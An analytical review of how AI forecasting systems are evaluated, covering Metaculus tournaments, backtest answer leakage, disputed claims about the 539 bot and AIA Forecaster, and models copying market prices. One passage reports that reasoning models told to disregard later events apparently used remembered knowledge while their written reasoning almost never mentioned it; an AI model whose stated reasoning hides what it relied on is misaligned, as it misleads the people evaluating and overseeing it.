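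That conclusion depended partly on who used which model. Few other entrants used o1 or o3, so the tournaments hardly tested how much good scaffolding could improve the strongest models. Scaffolding did help at least one bot with a weaker model. Wilson and Bash describe twsummerbot, which used GPT-4o and could choose which research tools to call. It finished 8th in early 2025 with an average peer score of 5.51. Metaculus's simple GPT-4o bot finished 44th with −5.53, and the two bots' 95% intervals did not overlap.

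By autumn 2025, Metaculus's simple bots had lost their advantage. The best one fell to 14th of 134 that season and placed 18th of 173 in spring 2026, roughly the top 10% both times. After surveying the autumn entrants, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses the leading models.

Among Metaculus's simple bots, o3 was the best model in mid-2025 and still came fourth of 65 in spring 2026. It scored 8.46, almost the same as GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort (8.62) and not clearly worse than GPT-5.1 with high effort, which came first with 11.32. Newer models seem to have brought only modest gains with this simple prompt, while the bot team had improved greatly against the Pros. So newer models may have helped mainly by making better use of elaborate scaffolding.

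Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. The figure is rough because the gap depends on how fast new models improve and how quickly bot makers learn to use them.

The choice of model still seems to matter. The ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered the spring 2026 survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version for their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Of the 33 bot features Metaculus tested, using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with a bot's score, at 0.42, but no feature was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Four had p-values below 0.05 before the correction, and chance alone would produce one or two.

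The successful systems do extensive research. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, runs several news and web searches in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide a question, so that a model can read them. According to Hindustan Times, the British startup Mantic gives its AI paywalled specialist data, and the startup Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy. No experiment has isolated the effect of these features. Large budgets don't seem essential, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026.

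### Placings in the Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament of roughly 40 to 60 questions. Some of these bots are Metaculus's own simple ones, and others are systems from outside developers:

| Cup | Metaculus's own bot | Leading outside bots |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter 2025 | 25th of 617 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 8th (ManticAI) |
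| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 3rd (Preseen) |
| Summer 2026 | – | 1st, 2nd and 5th |

The summer 2026 Cup, decided on 5 September, was the first that an AI won. The best placing among outside systems rose from eighth to third to first. The bot that placed 37th a year before that win was one of Metaculus's simple ones, so comparing the two results would exaggerate the progress.

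Metaculus's own bots did not improve steadily. Among entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of a Cup's questions, Metaculus ranked them 37th of 51 in summer 2025, 23rd of 42 in autumn and 33rd of 54 in spring 2026.

Luck has a large effect on Cup placings. In early 2025, one question was about how high the better of two Metaculus bots would finish. One of those bots forecast this much better than the crowd, and its score on that question alone moved it from 34th to 25th. Preseen came third in spring 2026 but missed the top five in the next Cup. Bots were first, fourth and fifth on the 20 August leaderboard, which de Neufville reproduces, and finished first, second and fifth about two weeks later.

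Alexander acknowledged the role of luck but took the spring 2026 placings as a sign that people and AIs were in a "statistical dead heat". One Cup of about 50 questions is too little evidence for that conclusion. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares Cup placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

The Cup also rewards persistence. Entrants can revise their forecasts as news comes in, and scores add up over the season, so a bot that answers every question and keeps its forecasts current has an advantage over a skilled person with less time. Such persistence may be useful in practice, but it makes a bot's rank a poor measure of how well it would do against someone who gave each question the same attention.

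A bot can also rank above most people without beating their combined forecast. One bot finished in the top 5% of the Cup for the first quarter of 2025, but when Wilson and Bash compared the combined forecast of all that Cup's entrants with a bot team's forecast on 27 questions, the crowd won by 4.8 points. With so few questions, that lead could have been luck.

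## Whether tests on already resolved questions can be trusted

Backtests give results immediately and can be much larger than Metaculus's contests between bots and Pros. Alur and colleagues tested their AIA Forecaster on 322 prediction markets at five dates each, for a total of 1,610 forecasts, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* covers 3,000 markets.

Developers can also run several versions of a system on the same questions. On 498 questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, a single run of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140 (lower is better). When Alur and colleagues asked another model to weigh the ten forecasts and write a better one, it scored 0.1168, worse than the simple average. A supervisor model that first searched for facts on which the ten runs disagreed scored best, at 0.1125. A live contest with 100 questions could not reliably detect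 differences this small.

A language model's training data may contain the answers to resolved questions, so a fair backtest needs questions about events after that data ends, which should be new to the model. In *Backtesting with LLMs*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, says the training data of most leading models ends within the past 12 months. Backtests of the best models can therefore use only a few months of questions and test only short-range forecasts.

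### How answers leak into a backtest

Paleka and colleagues describe three routes for leakage: the model's training data, its searches, and the choice of questions.

Developers publish the date when a model's training data ends to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model contains no later information. The date may not cover user feedback collected later. For GPT-4o, the official date was October 2023. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it had no information about such a meeting. When they told the model that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this may have been a good guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

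Searches restricted by date can still leak answers because web pages change. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize. Someone had presumably updated the page without changing its date.

Search results can reveal information about later events even when nobody has edited the old pages, because they are selected by a present-day search engine. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic. Articles that correctly predicted an event may also rank higher once it has happened, which would make a model that reads them seem better at forecasting than it is.

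A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the backtest is taking place in 2025 can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

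Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' backtest had this flaw. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was Yes. The flaw probably had little effect on the result. If it let the system answer all these questions perfectly, and the system would otherwise have scored its average of 0.179 on them, then its overall score without the flaw would have been about 0.007 worse, widening its deficit to the crowd from 0.030 to 0.037.

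The problem can be much worse when researchers write the questions afterwards from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model, with no access to news, to exploit patterns like this. It answered up to 80% of one set of four-option questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

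### How often date-limited searches leak

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common leakage is. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they collected about 100 web pages from Google, with its date filter set to exclude anything after the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. The open model gpt-oss-120b then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

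| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Major leakage (grade 3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| Answer revealed (grade 4) | 41% | 55% |

Some pages gave clues to the answer through a sidebar or an omission. For a question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but whose sidebar of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which strongly suggested the answer to a question about war by 2024.

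The model's grades are fairly reliable. El Lahib and colleagues checked 134 pages by hand and agreed with the model on 76% of them, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

They then measured how much leakage could help, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 that each had at least one page revealing the answer. With only leak-free pages, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244) and barely better than a constant forecast of 50% (0.25). With only the pages graded 3 or 4, it scored 0.108, which made it look like a strong forecaster.

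A typical backtest would gain less than this. The 93 questions all had a known leak, and the model saw the leaking pages without the 70 or so clean ones around them. On average, only 2.6 of the roughly 100 pages per question revealed the answer. A system that read 15 pages at random would see one of these at most about a third of the time, though a system that picked the most relevant pages would probably see one more often.

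Even so, the possible gain is large compared with the differences researchers want to measure. If leaks improved the score by 0.134 on 41% of questions and had no effect on the rest, the average would improve by 0.055, nearly twice the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd. Their backtest was probably less exposed to leaks, because they searched news services soon after the events. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 but on only 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because newer pages had had less time to change.

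### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If prompts could make a model disregard recent events, researchers could test it on decades of old questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompts can do this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these questions, 201 resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after every model's training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023.

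Without this instruction, the models did far better on the older questions than on the newer ones. The instruction removed 48% of that advantage. The older questions weren't much easier, since Metaculus users' early forecasts scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones.

A comparison of two models supports this explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. Given the same instruction, DeepSeek did better on questions from that quarter, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek did slightly worse, scoring 0.23 against 0.21.

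Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it used knowledge of later events. Li and colleagues found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the written reasoning from models trained to reason at length. Yet these models kept a larger advantage on the older questions (0.097) than the other models did (0.067), so they had apparently used what they remembered without mentioning it.

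Memory helps more on some questions than on others. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, where the events had received more coverage. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Opus 4.1 did no better on markets that had resolved before its training data ended (0.211) than on later ones (0.183), even without an instruction to forget. Many of the earlier markets were probably too obscure for the model to remember. The paper's other three Claude models are less informative, because their training data extended into the period the paper treats as new.

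### The 539 system

The best-known disputed backtest came from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced FiveThirtyNine, a bot that gave GPT-4o news articles and a prompt for weighing them. They tested it on 177 resolved Metaculus questions and limited its searches by date. Its accuracy was 87.7%, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference of about one question.

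The Brier scores were similarly close:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 539, raw | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| 539, after recalibration | 0.0934 |

The bot scored worse than the crowd until the researchers recalibrated it by adjusting its probabilities with a formula. They did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts, so the comparison favoured the bot. The test also had only 177 questions, too few to separate scores this close. If the difference between the bot's and the crowd's scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.0075, which is larger than either gap in the table.

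Phan and colleagues also claimed more than their test measured when they called their bot "superhuman." They explained that they meant "around crowd level in accuracy," reasoning that a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman because crowds outperform most individuals. They also acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events.

Critics quickly questioned whether the bot had reached even that level. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, tried one of Phan and colleagues' example questions, about an Israeli attack on Iran before May 2024. The commenter searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The first result had a listed date of August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024.

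Danny Halawi, the lead author of the 2024 news-search study, then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The new questions seem to have been harder, since the crowd also did worse, but the bot had nearly tied the crowd before and now trailed it by 0.054. Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions.

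Halawi's test doesn't prove that leakage produced the original result. He used the bot's own search code, so pages that leaked answers could have helped the bot on his questions too. The difference between the two tests may instead come from GPT-4o's training data or from a favourable choice of questions. One commenter wanted someone else to check the replication before relying on it.

The authors do not seem to have published a formal reply. AdamK, a commenter on the prediction market Manifold, pointed out that the bot's code did check for signs that a page had changed. The LessWrong reader confirmed this but doubted that the check would catch every leak. Metaculus offered to pay the model costs if the team entered the bot in its live tournament.

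Live results from that year give the claim little support. In ForecastBench's 2024 round, GPT-4o did worse than the public median even when given news articles and, on market questions, the crowd's forecasts. The 539 bot used a different prompt and search method, but these would have had to improve its accuracy a great deal for it to match Metaculus's more experienced crowd.

### The AIA Forecaster

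Alur and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2025, that their AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and checked it more carefully. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 and the superforecaster median scored 0.111 (p = 0.15). On a later version of the question set, the scores were 0.110 and 0.115 (p = 0.09). Both sides answered the same questions, unlike in the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 comparison.

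The system again took the lead only after recalibration; without it, the system scored 0.1125. This time the researchers also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, and the system stayed ahead even when they used the adjustment most favorable to the superforecasters.

The questions dated from July 2024, and the searches took place long afterwards, so there was a serious risk that they would leak later information. For one question about the share price of Tapestry, a fashion company, the search service returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page, despite a cutoff a year earlier. Alur and colleagues blocked some websites that often leaked, then used a language model to check 4,411 search responses for leaks, and it flagged 236.

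The researchers also checked 502 responses by hand to see how reliable the flags were. Of the 81 flagged responses in this sample, only 16 contained leaks, and the model had missed another nine leaks. From these error rates, they estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained leaks.

This figure is consistent with the 71% and 81% that El Lahib and colleagues found, because they counted questions with at least one leaking page among about 100. They found that roughly 1% of individual pages from Google revealed the answer. A low leak rate per search can also affect many questions. If each question used ten search responses and leaks occurred at random, a rate of 1.65% would expose about 15% of the questions to at least one leak.

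Alur and colleagues removed every flagged response to see whether leaks had affected the result. The score of a simpler version of the system, without the supervisor or recalibration, went from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they instead set the forecast to 50% on every question with five or more flags, the score was 0.1166. These small changes are reassuring, but the model that flagged leaks had missed nine of the 25 real ones in the hand-checked sample, so some leaks would have remained in both tests.

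Leaked answers could account for the system's entire lead over the superforecasters. The lead is only 0.003, and a system that averages about 0.11 could gain that much if the answers to 3% of the questions had leaked. The broader finding, that the system came close to superforecasters, is less sensitive to leaks. If the answers to 10% of the questions had leaked, the system's true score would be about 0.12, still better than the previous best model's 0.133.

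Leakage also affected some models much more than others. On the 1,610 market forecasts, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108 and appeared to beat both the other models and the market price, which scored 0.111. Alur and colleagues found that 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and called its performance a mirage. Backtests can therefore mislead even when they are used only to compare systems, because a system that searches more may score better partly by finding more leaks.

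A smaller doubt is when the training data ended for o3, the main model in Alur and colleagues' system. They give both October 2023 and May 2024. If the later date is right, the data ended less than two months before the questions opened, while Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months.

In the live test on 64 markets, where leakage was impossible, the system scored slightly better than the market price. In the larger backtest it had done worse than the market, scoring 0.126 to the market's 0.111 (lower is better). If leaks had improved its backtest scores, it should have done worse against the market in the live test than in the backtest. But the sample is too small to give this result much weight, and the live test did not include superforecasters.

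### Which backtested claims held up

Live results broadly supported Halawi and colleagues' main finding, that a system with news search was nearly as accurate as a human crowd. In ForecastBench's 2024 round, the best model was slightly less accurate than the public's median forecast when it could see human forecasts, and the gap was wider when it could not.

Live tests also supported part of a later backtest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best ones "ostensibly surpass" the human crowd but do significantly worse than a group of experts. By October 2025, the best models on ForecastBench had passed the general public but still trailed the superforecasters. The Metaculus crowd is harder to beat than the general public, so the ForecastBench result doesn't confirm that models had passed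 the Metaculus crowd.

The evidence on the AIA Forecaster is mixed. Alur and colleagues had reported that it matched superforecasters, but in January 2026 Bastani and colleagues still found superforecasters ahead of the best system on the live leaderboard. Likely parity came only in July, with a newer system. Alur and colleagues' system may have been well ahead of its rivals, or their backtest may have overstated its accuracy. A live contest between the AIA Forecaster and superforecasters would show which is true.

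### What a sound backtest needs

A model's release date is the safest limit on its knowledge, because a model can't have learned about events after its developer finished it. Few questions resolve after that date, so Paleka and colleagues accept a gap of a few months after the stated training cutoff. They also recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. Under that rule, a question about whether a war will begin before 2036 couldn't be used until 2036, even if the war had already begun.

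When a forecaster is tested on a resolved question, its searches need to use pages saved when the question was asked. FutureSearch collects 10,000 to 20,000 pages for each question when it first asks it, and its forecasting system later searches only those. Its first set of about 150 questions required about 1.5 million pages. El Lahib and colleagues also favour saved pages, but point out that FutureSearch's published benchmark used a live Google search to rank them, so later events could still affect which pages came first. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple search based on matching words, or one that uses only older language models. Either would avoid the ranking problem but probably find worse material.

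Removing leaking pages afterwards takes less work but can introduce another bias. Before its update, a page might have contained a wrong prediction that would have misled the forecaster. Deleting the page removes that prediction along with the leak, so the system may still look better than it would have at the time.

A backtest should also cover several periods, because one major event can affect many questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 that treats one result of the US presidential election as certain and answers every question about 2025 accordingly. If the guess is right, this forecaster may beat one that allows for both results. When researchers test many models on a single period, the winner may therefore just have made a lucky guess. They can reduce this risk by starting the forecasts at different dates, so that the tests don't all depend on the same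 election.

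## Whether models add anything to the human forecasts they see

Many of the questions researchers give models already have a human forecast, such as a market price or a tournament median. A model given this forecast can score well by repeating it, so a good score doesn't prove that the model has any forecasting skill of its own.

A model can score as well as a market without adding any information to the market's forecasts. Suppose a market gives 90% to an event that happens and 40% to one that doesn't. Its Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.085. A model that copies the market gets the same average, and so does a model that forecasts 60% and 10% without access to the market, so all three would tie on a leaderboard. Averaging the market's forecasts with the copier's leaves them unchanged. Averaging them with the independent model's gives 75% and 25%, which improves the score to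 0.0625 because the independent model's forecasts contain information that the market price lacks.

### What happened when models saw the price

In ForecastBench's 2024 round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score improved from 0.136 to 0.122 when Karger and colleagues gave the model the crowd's probabilities for the market questions. Its score on those questions improved from 0.133 to 0.107, while its score on dataset questions stayed at 0.138.

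Claude would have done even better by copying the market price. Alur and colleagues calculated that the price alone scored about 0.096 on the same market questions, and that the best model only matched it. The superforecasters scored 0.074, but their lead over the price fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Scoring unresolved questions against the crowd's latest forecast also favoured copying. If a market price moved from 36% to 40%, a model that had copied the earlier price got a squared error of 0.0016, while a model that had said 60% got 0.04. A model that was right to disagree with the crowd could get no credit for it until the crowd moved towards its forecast or the question resolved.

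The clearest case of copying came a year later, when Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompt. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since any good forecaster should mostly agree with an accurate market. Dominus also reports that half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to differ. But GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point, which is hard to explain without copying.

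The market price shown to the models was usually ten days old by the time the forecasts were due, so a model would have done better to look up and copy the current price. Across 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the old price scored 0.0843 and the price on the due date scored 0.0767, where lower is better.

Copying the supplied prices made the models look better than they were, but it also hid some of their progress. On market questions, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best scores improved by 0.015 a year when models saw prices and by 0.036 a year when they didn't.

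Dominus compared how the same models scored on the same questions with and without seeing the price. On the Brier Index, where always saying 50% scores 50, the models' median was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all the models' apparent skill came from the price, and their adjustments to it made the forecasts slightly worse overall.

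### How GPT-4 and Claude 2 used the crowd's median

Schoenegger and colleagues had already tested how well models use a human forecast, in a second study on the 31 questions from their twelve-model experiment. GPT-4 and Claude 2 first made their own forecasts. The researchers then told them the human median and asked them to revise their forecasts if appropriate, warning them against both ignoring the crowd and relying on it too much. Each model did this three times per question.

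| Model | Own forecast | After seeing the median | Plain average of own forecast and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved significantly, but the plain average was significantly more accurate than their revised forecasts. The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat three runs on the same question as independent.

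The models made larger revisions when they had started further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. These correlations don't show that the models judged well when to trust the crowd, because a forecaster who always moved exactly halfway to it would have a correlation of 1. That simple rule, which gives the plain average of the initial forecast and the crowd's, also scored better than the models' own revisions.

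The study by Schoenegger and colleagues doesn't settle whether the models had anything to add, because it compared the plain average of human and model forecasts with the models' revised forecasts but not with the human median alone.

### Whether a blend beats the crowd alone

A better test is to blend the model's forecast with the crowd's and see whether the blend beats the crowd. If the model has weight w and the crowd has the rest, then:

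blend's Brier score = (1 − w) × crowd's score + w × model's score − w(1 − w) × D

D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. If a model copies the crowd, D is zero and the two scores are equal, so blending the forecasts can't improve on the crowd. A model that is less accurate than the crowd can still help if its forecasts differ from the crowd's enough to make up for its worse score.

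Halawi and colleagues blended their news-search system's forecasts with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight because that ratio had worked best on their validation questions. The blend scored 0.146, against 0.149 for the crowd and 0.179 for the system. These scores imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the crowd's by about 24 percentage points, and that an equal blend would have scored about 0.150, no better than the crowd alone. The system's forecasts seem to have contained some information that the crowd's lacked, but only enough to justify a small weight.

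That information apparently came from the news. Without search or fine-tuning, the model disagreed with the crowd about as much as the full system did, but the blend scored 0.150, so disagreement helps only when the model has information to support it.

The blend helped more when the crowd was unsure. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, an equal blend scored 0.233 and the crowd 0.240. Halawi and colleagues give standard errors for the individual scores but not for the differences, so it is hard to say how much of these small gains is luck.

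Alur and colleagues found a slightly larger gain on their 1,610 market forecasts. They used regression to weight the AIA Forecaster against the market price, and scored each forecast with weights fitted on all the others. The AIA Forecaster received about a third of the weight, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47%, and the market price received the rest. The blend scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the AIA Forecaster alone.

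This is good evidence that a model can add information to an active market's forecasts, but leaked answers could also have produced the gain. A blend with these weights would show the same gain if leaks had revealed the answers to about 8% of the forecasts and the system had neither helped nor hurt on the rest.

On the 76 ForecastBench market questions, combining the system's forecast with the market price worsened its score from 0.075 to 0.079 (lower is better). There was little reason to expect an improvement, since the system had already received the price in its prompt. Without the price, the system scored 0.085, still better than the price's own 0.096, and copying can't explain that result. However, this was a backtest on few questions.

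### Two analyses of ForecastBench from 2026

Two analyses of ForecastBench's public data conclude that almost no model improves on the market price. Both warrant some caution, because one was written under the pseudonym Dominus and the other by a company that builds forecasting systems.

Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus's figure for the superforecasters matches their published index, so the basic arithmetic is sound.

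Dominus's main test compares the entries with the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as losing to the price "they were handed", which was ten days older. A model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore appear to lose to the market. The newer price is a fair standard for systems that can search the web, but not for models that saw only the prompt. In Dominus's rougher comparison with the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying that price would have, so a weaker form of the conclusion holds for most entries.

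The two strongest results came from Cassi AI's leading system, which beat the due-date price by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, who beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Neither p-value is corrected for the number of tests. Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out in July for ranking so high on market questions, and Dominus's test in August presumably used many of the same results.

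Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covers 25 rounds and about 371,000 resolved forecasts. The company fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the market price, added each model's forecast to it, and measured how much the log score improved. Even a useless extra variable makes such a formula fit slightly better, so the company subtracted the improvement expected from chance.

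The remainder was about 0.001 for the models and 0.09 for individual superforecasters. On the scale of Metaculus's head-to-head score, adding a model's forecast gains about 0.1 points, and adding a superforecaster's gains 9 points. Newer models added no more than older ones.

ForecastBench's own runs mostly give models a basic prompt and no news, which makes the result for models less surprising. A model whose training data ends months before the forecast is unlikely to have information that traders lack. Entries from outside developers, many of which include their own research, added about 0.004 on average, but that gain almost disappeared when the company excluded the best round.

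The superforecasters' figure is much less certain. It comes from one round in which 23 people each answered about 28 resolved market questions. When Vaticinus Research compared people and models on the same 56 questions, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.004 to 0.177. The superforecasters probably did add more than the models, but how much more is unclear from these data.

The two analyses also disagree about how accurate the market was on the superforecasters' questions. Vaticinus Research puts the market's Brier score at 0.131 on 56 questions, while Dominus puts it at 0.100 on 57. Vaticinus may have used the older price, which would give the superforecasters credit for news that came out later. That may not fully explain the gap, since the ten days made a difference of only 0.008 on Dominus's larger set. The superforecasters' median beat the market in both analyses, by 0.044 in one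 and 0.017 in the other.

Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had explored whether the top systems forecast independently or aggregate market prices "with extra steps". Dominus's figures partly answer this. A system that copied the due-date price would tie with the market, and one that copied the older price would lose to it, so copying either price would not explain Cassi's lead. The lead could come from skill or luck, or the system might have found better prices elsewhere, since ForecastBench takes its questions from four platforms and some events have markets on several sites.

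### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's account, this was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls to keep out later information. The AI did about as well as the market, but the newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

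The system's written explanations fit that conclusion. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices, as starting points.

Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters' forecast of a September 2025 rate cut. They gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one such success is weak evidence that they forecast better, because a market forecast of 92% would have scored almost as well, with a Brier score of 0.0064 against their zero.

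The superforecasters' longer record is stronger evidence. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the *Financial Times* journalist Joel Suss, who wrote that superforecasters had beaten the market on Fed decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were still doing so in 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, which summarises another of his articles, puts their average advantage over futures at 30% for 2024–2025. Good Judgment has a commercial interest and chose which results to publicise.

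The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the AI test covered only about 14 decisions. Rate decisions are also among the most heavily traded events in the world, so it is hard to find information that the price lacks. A tie on these decisions doesn't show that the same system would add nothing to a thinly traded market on Manifold.

Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices shifted towards an end to rate rises and the superforecasters, correctly, barely changed their forecasts. The weakness is plausible, but the example doesn't demonstrate it, because no AI took part.

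### Whether using the price counts against a model

Alur and colleagues defend models that use market prices, arguing that a good forecaster should use all available public information, including prices, and that people benefit from prices too. Some of ForecastBench's superforecasters used them. Bastani and colleagues expect more capable models to start looking up markets without being told to, which would make a ban on prices hard to enforce.

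There is good reason to let models use market prices, but their scores then don't measure independent skill. When an event has an active market, anyone can read the price for free, so a model that repeats it adds nothing. Many practical questions have no market, such as whether a particular supplier will miss a deadline. For those questions, the relevant score is the one a model gets without prices.

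## Which kinds of question models handle well or badly

An overall score averages results from very different kinds of question. On ForecastBench, AI systems matched superforecasters on questions about data series before any matched them on questions from prediction markets. Researchers are still building tests for other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a government changed a policy.

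### Market and dataset questions

ForecastBench gives equal weight to dataset and market questions. Bastani and colleagues give examples of both from September 2025. The dataset questions included whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later, and whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in a 30-day period. The market questions included whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of that month, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

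Karger and colleagues reported these Brier scores (lower is better) for the two types in 2024:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with human forecasts supplied | 0.138 | 0.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 |

Superforecasters were the most accurate on both dataset and market questions. Claude beat the public on dataset questions but lost to the public on market questions, even when it could see the crowd's forecasts.

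In October 2025, superforecasters still led on both dataset and market questions. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' results and projected that models would match superforecasters in June 2026 on dataset questions and in March 2026 on market questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, close to the projected date.

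AI systems took longer than projected to match superforecasters on market questions, perhaps because the projected trend relied on models that copied market prices. In April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on the Brier Index for these questions, where higher is better, and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. Good Judgment converts these to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. By July, Cassi AI's new system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

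Based on the figures in Dominus (2026), that lead is only 0.005 in Brier score, less than the uncertainty of about ±0.017 in the superforecasters' result alone.

The institute argues that dataset questions favour machines because they reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates. For the riots question, a forecaster can count how often a 30-day total exceeded the average for the previous year, then adjust for recent events. Riots tend to come in bursts, so the total probably exceeds the average less than half the time. A program can repeat this calculation for hundreds of questions, while a person with 20 questions and several dates for each will probably have to estimate. ForecastBench also gives models the current value of each series.

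Good Judgment agrees that machines have this advantage, but adds that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do that. Matching people on dataset questions therefore doesn't show that a language model can match the specialised statistical methods that already exist for many of them.

Good Judgment also argues that some market questions are "dataset questions in market clothing", such as those about casualties in ongoing wars or commodity prices on a given date. The institute's own examples support this. Both the India–Pakistan question and one about whether the US Centers for Disease Control would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026 depend on whether a count passes a threshold.

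Cassi's lead on market questions may therefore come partly from data analysis rather than judgment about new situations. The same may also be true of the lead superforecasters held in April, which Good Judgment called "commanding". The leaderboard combines all market questions into one score, so it doesn't show which kinds of question gave either side its lead.

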